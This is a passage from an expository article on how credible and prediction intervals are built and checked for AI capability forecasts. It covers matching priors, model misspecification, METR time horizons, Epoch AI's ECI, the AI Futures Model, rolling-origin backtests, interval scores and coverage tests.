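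The future curvature of a capability trend is a similar unknown. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) pointed out that the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, depends heavily on how much faster than exponential the growth will be. It added that there is little data on this. The forecaster's prior for the curvature will therefore strongly affect the coverage of any long-range interval.

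### Priors chosen for their coverage

A forecaster can also choose the prior so that the credible intervals have nearly the right coverage whatever the true parameter value is. Welch and Peers introduced these probability matching priors in 1963, and Ghosh (2011) reviews them in *Objective Priors*. A prior is first-order matching if the coverage error of its one-sided credible limits shrinks like 1/n, where n is the sample size, and second-order matching if the error shrinks like 1/n^(3/2).

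For a single parameter in a smooth model, there is exactly one first-order matching prior. This is the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information:

π(θ) ∝ √I(θ)

Ghosh gives an intuitive reason for this. If the data are normal with known variance, a flat prior for the mean gives credible intervals identical to the confidence intervals, so their coverage is exact. In other models the variance of the estimate, about 1/(n I(θ)), changes with θ. But if we measure the parameter on a new scale g(θ) whose slope is √I(θ), the variance is about 1/n everywhere. The problem then looks like the normal one, so a flat prior is right on the new scale. Converting that prior back to the original scale gives √I(θ).

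These priors require a correct model and independent observations as well, and they have some limits of their own:

- A second-order matching prior may not exist. Ghosh's example is the correlation between two normal variables with known means and variances.
- In models with several parameters, the matching prior depends on which parameter is of interest. A forecaster who reports both a growth rate and the date at which the trend crosses a threshold may need a different prior for each.
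- The theory assumes continuous data, and *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009) advises care in applying it to counts of successes and failures. Suppose an evaluator gives an AI ten independent tasks and calculates a 95 percent interval for its success rate from the Jeffreys prior. If the true rate is 22 percent, coverage is only 87 percent, although the average over the Jeffreys prior is exactly 95.

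A more basic problem with using matching priors in forecasting is that they can discard what the analyst knows. In the doubling-time example, the matching prior is flat. When the true doubling time is 4 months, it raises coverage from 41 to 95 percent, but only by ignoring everything the analyst knew about seven-month doublings. With few data points, the resulting interval may be too wide to be useful. Some other methods keep their coverage while still using prior information. Whether an expert should give up an honest prior to improve coverage is a separate question.

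### When the curve is wrong

Both of these methods rely on a correct model of the data. If the model is wrong, the posterior usually still settles on a single value as data accumulate. This value, which Bochkina calls the "best" parameter, brings the model as close as possible to the true distribution of the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that the posterior is approximately normal even then, but concluded that its credible sets are not valid confidence sets.

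A credible interval can miss its stated coverage because the posterior has the wrong width. Suppose a model assumes that each measurement has a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 2. With n measurements, the posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, but the standard deviation of the estimate is 2/√n. The 95 percent intervals are therefore half as wide as they should be, and they cover the true mean only 67 percent of the time, however large n becomes. Intervals can also be too wide, and *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) shows that either error is possible in models that learn from several groups of data.

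The other reason is that the best parameter of a wrong model may not be the quantity anyone wants to know. More data then shrinks the interval around the wrong value, and its coverage of the right one goes to zero.

In AI capability forecasts, the main risk is assuming the wrong curve shape. A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes and found that all of them matched the existing data equally well, but their forecasts differed by years. The 95 percent credible interval for the date when the time horizon reaches 125 years ran from June 2031 to October 2033 under steady exponential growth, and from July 2028 to March 2032 under a quadratic curve, which lets growth speed up. If the quadratic curve is right, the date will most likely come before the exponential model's interval begins.

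A commenter from METR noted under the post that data goes back to 2019 and guessed that exponential growth, or something slightly faster, would best fit the whole period. The earlier data would narrow the choice of curves only if the process that governed progress in 2019 still governs it now. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) instead fitted METR's series with an S-curve, which eventually levels off. The paper did not test the curve on held-out data because there were too few data points, and it stated that a plateau was not certain.

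### Smoothness priors

Forecasters could try to avoid choosing a curve by using a flexible model with a smoothness prior, which allows almost any shape but makes abrupt changes unlikely. The data can determine how smooth the curve should be. The theory for models with a fixed number of parameters does not apply here, because the curve has infinitely many.

Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015) studied this approach in *Frequentist Coverage of Adaptive Nonparametric Bayesian Credible Sets*. They describe a curve by an infinite list of coefficients, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, with later coefficients representing finer detail. The prior gives the i-th coefficient a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance i^(−1−2α). A larger α makes the later coefficients smaller and the curve smoother. The method picks the α under which the data are most probable and then draws a credible region around the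 estimated curve.

They prove that for some true curves, which they call "inconvenient truths", the coverage of this region falls to zero along a sequence of ever larger samples. At any sample size, noise hides all the coefficients beyond a certain point, so the method estimates smoothness from the earlier ones. If the last coefficients before that point happen to be zero and larger ones follow, the method overestimates the curve's smoothness and makes the region too narrow. In one of their simulations, the estimated curve was far from the truth at certain noise levels, but the credible region around it was very thin.

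The same paper also shows that the regions do contain the truth if the fine detail of the curve roughly continues the pattern of the coarse detail and the analyst enlarges the regions by a suitable constant factor. Almost every curve drawn from one of these priors has this property, so anyone who believes the prior can dismiss the exceptions as having probability zero. Like the average coverage theorem, this defence depends on the truth behaving like a draw from the prior.

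Choosing a prior that is rougher than the true curve also restores coverage, but makes the estimate less accurate. It also requires knowing how rough the true curve is, and Szabó and colleagues point out that we never know this. Their results are for a curve with measurements throughout its range. A forecast extends the curve to dates with no measurements, so its coverage depends even more on the prior's assumptions about the curve at those dates.

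## What the intervals in AI capability forecasts include and leave out

Forecasters of AI capability attach intervals to four quantities: the measured score of one system, the slope of a trend, a future score, and the date a score passes a threshold. All four intervals can be labeled "90 percent", but their widths differ greatly, and a reader who mistakes one for another will misjudge how uncertain the forecast is.

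### Four intervals from one trend

Epoch AI's ECI data provide an example of each. The intervals for Claude Fable 5 and for January 2027 are Epoch AI's own. The slope interval comes from an ordinary least-squares line fitted to the 13 record scores since September 2024. The range of dates shows when Epoch AI's prediction limits pass 165.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
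| Score of one system, Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| Slope of the trend, in points a year | 14.2 | 13.1 to 15.3 |
| Score of the next leading system, if released on 1 January 2027 | 170.0 | 166.2 to 176.4 |
| Date on which the leading score passes 165 | late August 2026 | late April to late November 2026 |

The interval for a single score reflects the limited number of benchmark results behind it. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores further from those two points also tend to be less certain. GPT-5.1 scored 149.6 with an interval 2.3 points wide, while Claude Fable 5's interval is 6.4 points wide.

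A forecast range based only on the slope interval is likely to be too narrow. Extending the trend from its level on 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 came out, to 1 January 2027 at the lowest and highest slopes in the table gives a range from 169.3 to 170.6. This is about one-eighth as wide as Epoch AI's prediction interval. If Epoch AI's prediction interval is right, the narrower range would contain the actual score only about one time in six.

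The narrow range includes uncertainty in the line's slope but leaves out three other sources of error. The first is uncertainty in the line's height, which widens the range to between 168.4 and 171.6. The second is that a new system will not land exactly on the line. The 13 systems scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which widens the range further, to between 167.3 and 172.6. The third is error in the scores themselves, which accounts for the rest of the width. More data would narrow the slope interval almost without limit, but the scatter alone would keep a 90 percent prediction interval at least 3.8 points wide.

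Epoch AI combines these errors by averaging over the 500 refits described earlier. For a future date t, its predictive distribution is

F(x | t) = average over d of F_ν((x − a_d − b_d t) / s_d)

where a_d and b_d are the intercept and slope in resample d, s_d is the scatter around that line, and F_ν is a Student t distribution, which resembles a bell curve with heavier tails. The 5th and 95th percentiles of this average are the limits. The formula treats each fitted line as exact, though, so it has no separate term for the error in drawing a line through only 13 systems. The usual regression formula would make the scatter part about a quarter wider by January 2027.

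All of these errors also affect an interval for a date, and dividing each one by the slope gives its size in time. At 14.2 points a year, an error of one point in the score moves the date by 26 days. The seven-month range in the table is only approximate, because Epoch AI's limits apply to one new system at a given date. If companies release several, the best of them may pass 165 sooner.

### From task results to a doubling time

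METR's time horizon takes more steps to calculate. Alexander Barry set them out in a March 2026 note for METR:

1. METR's roughly 230 tasks, each with a length in human time, fall into about 80 families of similar tasks.
2. Each AI attempts each task, typically eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. For each AI separately, METR fits the logistic curve given earlier. In terms of the 50 percent time horizon h, the chance of success is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A task in a family of n tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.
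4. To get an interval for h, METR bootstraps families, then tasks within them, then attempts, and takes the middle 95 percent of the refitted horizons.

METR then fits a least-squares line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates, and the slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian stress that METR estimates the horizons without using the release dates, so the method does not build exponential growth into them.

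The logistic curve also gives a horizon for any other success rate. For 80 percent, setting p = 0.8 and solving for t gives h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, h is 12 hours and β is about 0.6, so the 80 percent horizon is about 70 minutes. Both horizons depend on the same h and β, so they are not separate measurements. Thomas Kwa points out in METR's January note that an AI can get better at long tasks and end up with a lower 80 percent horizon.

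The bootstrap accounts for chance variation in which tasks METR included and how the attempts went. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. But every resample uses the same type of curve and the same recorded task lengths, so errors in either do not widen the interval.

### Choices that move the estimate

Barry tested how much such choices matter, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, which was close to exhausting METR's tasks. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AIs sometimes fail them. These failures are so improbable under a steep curve that the fitting procedure flattens it. There are no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the other end, so the flatter curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50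 percent horizon fell, even though the altered data gave it more successes.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 percent time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | 9 hours |
| Publicly available tasks left out | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Public tasks left out and noise corrected | 5 hours 20 minutes |

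The correction for noise is the least certain of these. Barry estimates that 80 percent of individual human times are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of expert guesses are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest AIs. To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the task lengths, saw how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. Barry could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60 percent. ErnestScribbler's robustness check, described earlier, measured how much this noise widens the intervals, whereas Barry's correction moves their centre.

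Barry concludes that reasonable alternatives generally stay inside METR's intervals. The intervals could still have less than 95 percent coverage, because most of the alternatives lower the estimate. Suppose METR's 95 percent interval spans a factor of two in each direction, and the true horizon is consistently 30 percent below the estimate the method tends to give. The bias is then about one standard error on a logarithmic scale, and the interval covers the truth only 83 percent of the time.

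A bias of this size does little harm to a forecast if it affects every AI equally. Lowering all horizons by 30 percent leaves the slope unchanged and delays the forecast date for any threshold by half a doubling time, or about two months at METR's 131 days. But Barry found little effect on the 50 percent horizons of AIs before Claude Opus 4.5. If the bias grew steadily from nothing to 30 percent over two years of data, the true doubling time would be about 144 days instead of 131. Human times are also scarcest for the longest tasks, where they matter most. A statistician who works with METR commented under a reanalysis of METR's data that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had human times and the rest relied on estimates.

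Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption, that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined polynomial pieces:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Each AI has its own ability α, but all AIs share the slope β and the curve f. The model fits the shape of f to the data, with the constraint that f never decreases. The fitted curve is close to straight overall but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AIs. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

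Their second version uses item-response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. It gives each task its own difficulty, partly explained by how long the task takes humans and which task family it belongs to, and allows repeated attempts at a task to have similar outcomes. If attempts were independent, an AI's attempts at a given task would all succeed or all fail about 60 percent of the time. In METR's data this happened 83 percent of the time, so eight attempts provide much less information than eight independent trials would.

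Both versions predicted held-out results better than a logistic baseline on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used. The estimates changed most for six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95 percent intervals. Resampling could not have revealed this, because METR fitted a logistic curve to every resample.

For the strongest AIs, the curves nearly coincide, so the new estimates don't overturn METR's recent results. But nobody knows whether f stays straight for tasks longer than those METR has. METR's usual threshold for a one-month horizon is 167 working hours, more than five times as long as its longest task. A forecast of when AI will reach that threshold depends on the trend continuing over time and on the link between task length and difficulty holding far beyond the data.

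### The shape of the trend

Jonas Moss's Bayesian reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, also uses item-response theory, but adds a curve for how ability changes over time. As the previous section noted, its four shapes fit the existing data about equally well. Their 95 percent credible intervals for reaching a 50 percent time horizon of one month and of 125 years were:

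| Shape of the trend | One month | 125 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear (steady exponential growth in the horizon) | March 2028 to May 2029 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic (growth speeds up) | March 2027 to October 2028 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law (growth can speed up or slow down) | May 2027 to January 2029 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating (ability levels off) | almost never | almost never |

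The linear and quadratic shapes give average crossing dates that are 10 months apart for the one-month horizon and 31 months apart for 125 years. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled about six times, from 4 minutes to a little over 5 hours. Reaching 125 years would take at least 15 more doublings, so a bend too slight to see in the data can change the crossing date by years.

Each interval in the table assumes that its own shape is correct. A forecaster who is unsure can take a weighted average of the shapes. Bayes' rule then adjusts the weights according to how well each shape predicted the data. The shapes all did about equally well, so the final weights are almost the same as the initial ones, and the forecaster's assumptions about shape largely determine the long-range forecast. With half the weight on linear and half on quadratic, the 95 percent interval for 125 years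 would run from roughly September 2028 to July 2033. Even a 10 percent weight on quadratic would move the lower end of the linear interval from June 2031 to about the spring of 2029.

Moss also tried a curve with a singularity, a finite date at which ability becomes infinite. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior, so a credible interval for it from this model would reflect the prior and almost nothing from METR's data.

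Under the linear shape, the doubling time is between 3.7 and 5.1 months with 95 percent probability. The power-law fit did not support growth slower than exponential. Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exactly known.

Testing more measures of capability has not settled what shape the growth curve takes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures, including the ECI and METR's horizons, and judged them mainly by how well they predicted the following six months. On three measures, a pair of straight lines did best, with a steeper line for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) than for other models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. On the fourth measure,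 a single straight line did best. A six-month test also cannot distinguish between curves that are similar over those six months, even if their forecasts for 2032 differ widely.

### A simulation with judgement as input

One way to choose a shape is to model the causes of progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does this by simulating how AI might automate its own development. It has three stages:

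- AI takes over coding. This stage ends with an "automated coder", which can replace all of a company's programmers.
- AI improves at choosing and interpreting experiments, until it can replace the company's human researchers as well.
- AI continues to improve itself, up to the limits of intelligence.

The model starts from METR's trend and adjusts it for changes in computing power, human labour and the speed-up from AI's own research. It then runs many simulations with different input values, and the results form a probability distribution for each date. The authors state that only some of the inputs are grounded in data and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

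One of these guesses is the time horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* reports that one expert's 80 percent range for a similar milestone, used in an earlier version of the model, was 16 to 4,000 hours. The upper end is about eight doublings above the lower, or nearly three years of progress at METR's 131 days per doubling and over four and a half years at seven months per doubling. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had an 80 percent range that extended to a time horizon of 1,200 years, because METR's tasks might be a poor guide to real work.

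The forecast also depends on the shape of the trend. According to METR's January note, changing how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes can move the forecast date of the first automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, preferred growth that speeds up, and found that a purely exponential trend delayed the date by five years, to 2034.

The forecasters then adjust the simulation results by hand. In December 2025, Lifland moved the median date for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and shortages of training data. The final interval therefore combines simulation results with a personal judgement about how far to trust the simulation.

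Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more ways to date the automated coder. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In a simplified version of the uplift method, the uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The time remaining is

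5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

Anthropic's employees, however, reported an average uplift of 4 in a survey, and the doubling time derived from such surveys was about 3.5 months. Those figures would give only 9 months. Kokotajlo used more cautious values because employees probably overestimate their uplift and other researchers thought the doubling time was longer. This choice alone moves the date by a year.

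The methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters would be.

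In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues updated the model by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's new estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance. In the remaining futures, the median date for an AI that can replace human researchers was February 2027. This update follows Bayes' rule, but the resulting forecast depends on what they had assumed about a small and unusual group of futures.

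### What each method leaves out

| Method | What its interval includes | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's ECI trend | Errors in scores, scatter around the line | A change of slope, other shapes of trend, skills that benchmarks do not test |
| METR's horizon for one AI | Luck in the choice of tasks and in the attempts | Shape of the success curve, errors in task lengths, other kinds of work |
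| METR's doubling time | The same sampling errors, carried into the trend | Changes in the trend, biases that grow with task length |
| Moss's reanalysis | Differences in difficulty between tasks, uncertainty about the parameters of one shape | Which shape is right, errors in human times |
| AI Futures Model | The authors' uncertainty about their inputs | Data shortages, automation of hardware research, errors in the model's structure |

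Some of these omissions are larger than the intervals. METR's January note reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. An interval for software tasks that spans a factor of two in each direction therefore cannot be applied to office work in general.

Trend lines also leave out changes in what drives progress. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled the growth rate of the time horizon as proportional to the growth rate of computing power used for research and training. They applied OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the model, a 50 percent horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80 percent horizon of the same length arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

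Their evidence for the proportional relationship comes from only two families of models, and they assume that computing power, not research labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. This assumption rules out the self-reinforcing automation that drives the AI Futures Model. The two forecasting models therefore depart from the trend in opposite directions, for reasons that an interval around the trend does not account for.

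A deliberate slowdown could delay progress too. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow development and an automated coder arrives late, nobody will be able to count the forecast as a hit or a miss, because its condition was not met.

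## How to test interval forecasts against past outcomes

An interval that leaves out a source of error tends to contain the outcome less often than it should. To measure the shortfall, an analyst can wait until published forecasts come due or run a backtest, which applies the forecasting method to past data as if the outcomes were still unknown. Both approaches need an observable outcome, so they apply only to prediction intervals. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, concentrate on predictions for this reason.

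### The rolling-origin backtest

The usual design for a series that develops over time is the rolling-origin backtest. The analyst picks several past dates, called origins, and forecasts from each one in turn:

1. Fix the target, the horizon and the nominal level. "AI progress" is too vague. "The longest 50 percent time horizon that METR will have published six months from now, on version 1.1 of its tasks" is a usable target.
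2. Choose the origins, such as the first day of every quarter.
3. At the first origin, assemble the data as they stood on that day. This means removing later models and undoing later corrections.
4. Fit the model to those data alone. If the method involves choosing a curve, make that choice again here.
5. Record the interval, and preferably the whole predictive distribution.
6. Move forward to the next origin and repeat steps 3 to 5.
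7. Compare the recorded intervals with the outcomes, separately for each horizon.

Testing a model on randomly held-out data, as machine-learning researchers often do, does not work for these forecasts because the model could learn from days after the ones it has to predict. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) gives this reason for using 48 start dates, one week apart. From each date, every method forecast the next 30 days for 38 houses, which produced 54,720 forecasts per method.

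The analyst also has to decide how much past data to fit the forecasting model to. *conformalForecast* (2026) describes a software package for such tests that offers both an expanding sample, which keeps all observations since the start, and a rolling window, which keeps only the most recent ones. A rolling window adapts sooner when a trend changes, but in AI it may leave only a handful of leading AI models as data.

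Step 3 is the hardest for AI forecasts. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake that had affected its published measurements, so a backtest with an origin in February should use the uncorrected numbers. The ECI is even harder to reconstruct. Epoch AI fixes its scale partly by the score of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so nobody could have calculated today's scores before then. A strict backtest from 2024 would have to rebuild the index from the benchmarks that existed at the time.

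In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran this type of test on openly available models. They sorted the models into four consecutive periods ending in March 2025. For each of the first three periods, they estimated the accuracy that 98 percent of models trained with a given amount of computing power stay below, then checked what share of models in the next period also stayed below it. The share was within two percentage points of 98 percent on four of six benchmarks, but on hard mathematics too many newer models exceeded the estimate in the earliest comparison. They tested only amounts of computing power that occurred in both periods, so the result does not cover models trained with more computing power than any before them.

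The origin can also move along a scale other than time, such as training cost. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) fitted formulas for a model's error to cheaper training runs and tested them on roughly the most expensive tenth. This is closer to what a forecaster of leading models needs, because the test runs lie beyond the data used for fitting.

### How hindsight gets in

A backtest can follow all seven steps and still benefit from hindsight, because the person who designed the model already knew the outcomes. METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, after comparing exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves on data since 2019. A backtest that uses the exponential trend to forecast from 2022 would therefore rely on a measure and a curve that METR settled on three years later.

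Testing several models on the same past forecasts makes it more likely that an overconfident one will appear well calibrated. Suppose an analyst tries eight models on the same ten forecasts, and each model's 90 percent intervals really have 70 percent coverage. Each model has a 15 percent chance of capturing at least nine of the ten outcomes. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one model did this well would be 73 percent. Similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same forecasts, so the real figure would be lower, but the best of the eight backtests will still tend to overstate its model's coverage.

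*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes subtler leaks. If an analyst in 2025 tests a forecaster on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, a forecaster who knows the date of the test can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. The paper recommends using only questions whose possible answers could all be known by the time of the test.

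A forecast of when AI will reach a milestone can count as a hit only after the milestone arrives, so early arrivals are recorded first. An analyst who scores only the milestones reached so far will see too many outcomes at the early end of the intervals, even if the forecasters were well calibrated.

Revised data can also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer contain the original figures. Language models used as forecasters may have been trained on data about events after their stated cutoff date, and search engines often return newer pages despite a date restriction.

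Researchers can limit hindsight by fixing the method before they see the test data. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) reports a study whose researchers froze their code before opening the blind data and logged every deviation. They disclosed that a script had printed the average and spread of the blind returns before the freeze, but said they had seen no forecasts or individual values.

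Forecasts published in advance are better evidence than backtests, since the forecaster could not have adjusted the model to fit the outcome. Paleka and colleagues describe asking about the future, waiting, and scoring the answers as the gold standard, but the wait can last months or years. For a method invented this year, a backtest may be the only evidence available. It is most useful when the result is bad, because a model that misses too often even with hindsight is unlikely to do better on future outcomes.

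### Hits, misses and the probability integral transform

The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of outcomes so far that fell inside their forecast intervals. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of language models as forecasters, found hit rates between 61.5 and 79.1 percent for intervals that should have contained 90 percent of outcomes.

Analysts should also count misses above and below the interval separately. A central 90 percent interval leaves 5 percent of the probability on each side. If all the misses lie above the intervals, the forecaster is underestimating progress, and moving the intervals up may help more than widening them.

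When forecasters give a whole distribution, the probability integral transform (PIT) uses more of it. It is the probability that the forecast gave to a value no higher than the outcome:

PIT = F(y)

where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution and y is the outcome. The analyst in the first section forecast a time horizon of about 34 hours, with a 90 percent range from 17 to 68. If METR measured 60 hours, the PIT would be about 0.91. An outcome lies inside the central 90 percent interval when its PIT is between 0.05 and 0.95.

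Over many calibrated forecasts, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they pile up at both ends, the distributions are too narrow, and if they cluster in the middle, the distributions are too wide. If most are near 1, outcomes keep coming in higher than expected. This bias can show up before there are many misses. For example, ten outcomes with PIT values between 0.8 and 0.95 are all hits, but a calibrated forecaster would almost never produce ten in a row.

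### Width and the interval score

A forecaster can reach exactly 90 percent coverage with intervals that give readers no useful information. On nine questions out of ten, the forecaster gives a range so wide that it must contain the answer, and on the tenth gives a range that cannot contain it.

The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain it for forecasts of COVID-19. For an interval from l to u with a nominal level of 1 − α, the score is

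- u − l if the outcome y is inside the interval
- (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l
- (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u

Lower scores are better. For a 90 percent interval α is 0.1, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside costs 20 units.

The factor 2/α makes the score proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the percentiles they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster raises the upper limit u by a small amount d. This always adds d to the width, and it reduces the penalty by (2/α) × d whenever the outcome lies above the limit. The added width equals the expected reduction in the penalty when the probability of an outcome above u is α/2, which is 5 percent for a 90 percent interval. The same argument applies to the lower limit, so the best limits for a 90 percent interval are the forecaster's 5th and 95th percentiles.

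The following table shows long-run averages for four forecasters whose outcomes vary around their best estimate with a standard deviation of 1 point, following a bell curve:

| Interval given | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct 90 percent interval | 90 percent | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Half as wide | 59 percent | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Twice as wide | 99.9 percent | 6.6 | 6.6 |
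| 10 points either way nine times in ten, otherwise a single value 10 points too high | 90 percent | 18 | 38 |

The first and last forecasters have the same coverage, and the last one's score is nine times as bad.

One outcome is not enough to compare forecasters, because a narrow interval can contain it by luck. In the previous section, Epoch AI's interval for January 2027 ran from 166.2 to 176.4, while a range based only on the slope ran from 169.3 to 170.6. Epoch AI's interval gets 10.2 whether the next leading system scores 170 or 172, but the narrow range gets 1.3 at 170 and 29.3 at 172.

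Scores for near and distant forecasts should usually stay separate. Bracher and colleagues warn that scores for distant forecasts vary more and can dominate an average. For time horizons, which grow by multiplication, it also makes sense to score the logarithm, so that a miss by a factor of two gets the same penalty at one hour as at 100 hours.

If forecasters give several intervals, analysts can combine the scores. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts for the United States, asked teams for a median and 11 intervals, and Bracher and colleagues describe a weighted interval score that averages over all of them. The logarithmic score, another proper score, instead depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome. In one of their examples, two forecasts had 95th percentiles of 118 and 128, and the outcome was 190. The first forecast had the better logarithmic score because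 its distribution was wider and gave 190 slightly more probability. The second had the better weighted interval score because it was closer to the outcome. Bracher and colleagues consider the second arguably more useful to someone deciding how many hospital beds to prepare.

### The tests of Kupiec and Christoffersen

A hit rate below 90 percent may be bad luck. Banks and their regulators have had to distinguish bad luck from bad forecasts since the 1990s, because banks report a "value at risk", a loss that they should exceed on only 1 percent of days. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell 2005) describes the tests that economists developed for this purpose.

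Paul Kupiec's test, from 1995, compares the number of misses with the number expected. With T forecasts, I misses, a promised miss rate α and an observed miss rate a = I/T, the statistic is

K = 2 × [(T − I) log((1 − a)/(1 − α)) + I log(a/α)]

K is zero when the observed and stated rates are equal, and it grows as they move apart in either direction. If the intervals are accurate and the misses are independent, K exceeds 3.84 about 5 percent of the time in large samples. Seven misses among thirty 90 percent intervals give K = 4.5, which is evidence against the forecaster. Five misses among twenty give K = 3.7, just below 3.84. With so few forecasts, an exact binomial calculation is safer than this approximation.

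Kupiec's test ignores the order of the misses. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, objected that most earlier work tested only the overall miss rate, even where the size of forecast errors clearly changed over time. A forecaster's 90 percent intervals could be too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones, and still contain the outcome 90 percent of the time overall.

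Christoffersen's test checks whether a miss is more likely just after another miss. For example, a series of 40 quarterly forecasts with 90 percent intervals, each for the following quarter, might have four misses in a row in the middle. The miss rate is 10 percent, as expected, so Kupiec's statistic is zero. But a miss followed three of the four misses and only one of the 35 hits before the final forecast. Christoffersen's statistic for independence is 12.2, far above the 5 percent threshold of 3.84. Adding the two statistics gives a joint test of coverage and independence, with a threshold of 5.99.

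In AI forecasting, a run of misses would naturally result from a change in the growth rate that the model was slow to reflect. However, a test for such runs suits only forecasts whose periods do not overlap. If someone issues a six-month forecast every month, one surprising release can cause several misses in a row even when every forecast was reasonable.

Both tests often fail to detect bad models. Campbell reports Kupiec's finding that a year of daily data gives only a 65 percent chance of catching a bank whose losses exceed its limit on 3 percent of days instead of 1 percent. Two years of data raise the chance to about 90 percent. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, tried seven wrong models on simulated samples of 250 trading days, and the joint test detected five of them less than 40 percent of the time. Such rare misses are harder to check than the 10 percent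 miss rate expected of a 90 percent interval, but AI forecasters have far fewer than 250 forecasts to test.

### How many forecasts are enough

Suppose an analyst wants to detect intervals that are too narrow, with at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly blaming a forecaster whose 90 percent intervals are accurate. For ten independent intervals, the analyst must wait for four misses, since an accurate forecaster has three or more about 7 percent of the time. The binomial distribution gives the chance of detecting a bad forecaster:

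| Independent 90 percent intervals | Misses needed | Chance of blaming an accurate forecaster | Chance of detecting 80 percent coverage | Chance of detecting 70 percent coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4 | 1.3 percent | 12 percent | 35 percent |
| 20 | 5 | 4.3 percent | 37 percent | 76 percent |
| 30 | 7 | 2.6 percent | 39 percent | 84 percent |
| 100 | 16 | 4.0 percent | 87 percent | over 99 percent |

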